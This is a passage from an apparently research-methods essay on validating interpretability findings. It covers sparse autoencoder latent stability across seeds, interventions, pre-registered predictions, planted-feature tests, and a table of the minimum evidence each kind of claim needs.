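But when Li, Kaufmann and colleagues switched these heads off, they found that some had been suppressing the nesting rule. The attention pattern reliably indicated the rule but was not the mechanism behind it. Switching off a head also had an effect on ordinary strings that was only weakly related to its effect on the new strings, so researchers should repeat an intervention on the kind of input that their claim covers. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) proposes using such predictions to find where a model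 will fail, but notes that detecting these failures in advance is still difficult.

The researcher with the film-review explainer could copy this design. Suppose her tool marks "beautifully shot" as the reason for positive verdicts, but most reviews with that phrase also contain a high star rating. She collects 100 reviews that contain the phrase and a low rating. Before running the model, she writes down that at least 70 verdicts will be positive if the phrase matters more, and at most 30 if the rating does. She will treat any number in between as undecided.

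She should also record what attention alone would predict. If the phrase has the largest attention weight in these reviews, a correct prediction supports her claim about the model but doesn't show that the explainer adds anything to attention.

### Replication across seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in another to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same match and both similarities were at least 0.7.

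In an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the latents were shared between SAEs. On the smaller Pythia 160M, 42 per cent were shared, and when nine SAEs were compared, about 35 per cent of latents still appeared in only one. Larger dictionaries reduced the overlap and longer training increased it. TopK SAEs were less consistent than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty.

A latent that doesn't recur can still be meaningful. One latent in the study responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865. Its counterpart in the other SAE was almost unrelated, with a similarity of 0.10.

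In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, though this study used smaller dictionaries and an easier matching rule. Most latents recurred in either almost all runs or almost none. The stable latents accounted for most of the SAEs' ability to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions, while the unstable ones often responded to punctuation or fragments of words.

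As a group, the unstable latents covered nearly the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise. Two random directions in the same ten-dimensional region typically have a similarity of only about 0.3, which is too low to count as a match. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with planted features: SAEs found the right region but not the individual features.

Stability also depends on how many latents are active at a time. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64 per cent of latents were stable with 64 active, 56 per cent with 128, and almost none with 256. A broader finding can replicate even when the latents don't. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks that solve physics equations and found an average similarity of only about 0.35 between matched latents from different SAE seeds, but its result on where causal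 effects are concentrated held across retrained networks.

### How a shared prior raises agreement

Repeated runs support a finding only if they could have produced different results. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), that all of its SAEs started from the same random seed. They suspect that an earlier success in matching latents between layers depended on the shared seed.

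Borrowed structure can also make separate runs agree, as may happen when every run of S²AE uses the same attention regions. Fel and colleagues compared several ways of building a dictionary for the image model DINOv2. The most stable was Convex-NMF, an older method that builds its directions from averages of the data. Its stability was 0.933, but it explained only 55 per cent of the variance, while the far less stable TopK SAE explained almost 90 per cent.

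Suppose that without a borrowed prior, a latent recurs 70 per cent of the time if it represents something the model uses and 20 per cent of the time if it doesn't. Starting from even odds, a recurrence raises a researcher's confidence to 78 per cent. If a shared prior increases these rates to 95 and 85 per cent, a recurrence raises her confidence only to 53 per cent. For stronger evidence, she can look for latents that also appear when she trains without the prior, or with regions from a separately trained model.

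Runs on the same subject model also can't show that a finding applies to other models. Biderman and colleagues point out that most studies of circuits examine a single model, often at one stage of training. They add that averaging over seeds is a choice to treat the differences between them as noise. That choice is reasonable for SAE seeds when the claim is about the subject model, but riskier for the subject model's own seeds, because networks with the same training accuracy can follow different rules, as the bracket experiment showed. A finding that fails to replicate in a second model may still be true of the first.

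### The order of tests and the least evidence for each claim

A researcher can start with the cheaper tests and stop if the finding fails one that her claim depends on. The usual order of cost is:

1. **Human labels.** If a labelled data set exists, scoring latents needs only the trained SAE and the subject model. A check on a judge model adds a few hours of people's time.
2. **Interventions.** Each latent and its controls need extra runs of the subject model, but no training.
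3. **Predictions on shifted inputs.** These need little computing, but someone has to write or collect inputs that separate the rival explanations.
4. **Planted features or rules.** An SAE on SynthSAEBench takes 15 to 20 minutes to train on one fast GPU. Tools that borrow attention or gradients need a network that has them, such as the models released with Pando.
5. **Replication across explainer seeds.** Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU for each SAE, so three seeds with the prior and three without would take about 72 hours. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* offers a cheaper first look, since statistics from a single run predicted which latents were stable with an AUC of 0.869.
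6. **Replication across subject models.** This repeats the training, and often the labelling and interventions, for every new model.

The next table gives the minimum evidence each kind of claim needs. These minimums apply only if the researcher tests the finding on data she did not use to choose it.

| Claim | Least evidence |
|---|---|
| The explainer follows the borrowed signal. | Agreement with that signal on new inputs |
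| The latents match human concepts. | A better score against human labels than an explainer with a placebo prior of the same form and strength |
| The model uses what a latent represents. | An intervention that changes the predicted answers more than unrelated ones, and more than switching off equally active or influential latents does |
| The explanation predicts the model's behaviour. | A prediction fixed in advance, on inputs where rival explanations disagree, that beats a black-box baseline |
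| The explanation describes how the model reaches its answer. | Such a prediction, together with interventions on the proposed steps, separately and in sequence |
| The method recovers true features. | Recovery of planted features, including some that don't fit the prior, with the claim limited to similar data |
| A latent is not an accident of one training run. | Recurrence across seeds, including runs without the borrowed prior |
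| The finding holds for models in general. | The evidence for the original claim, repeated in several separately trained models of different kinds |
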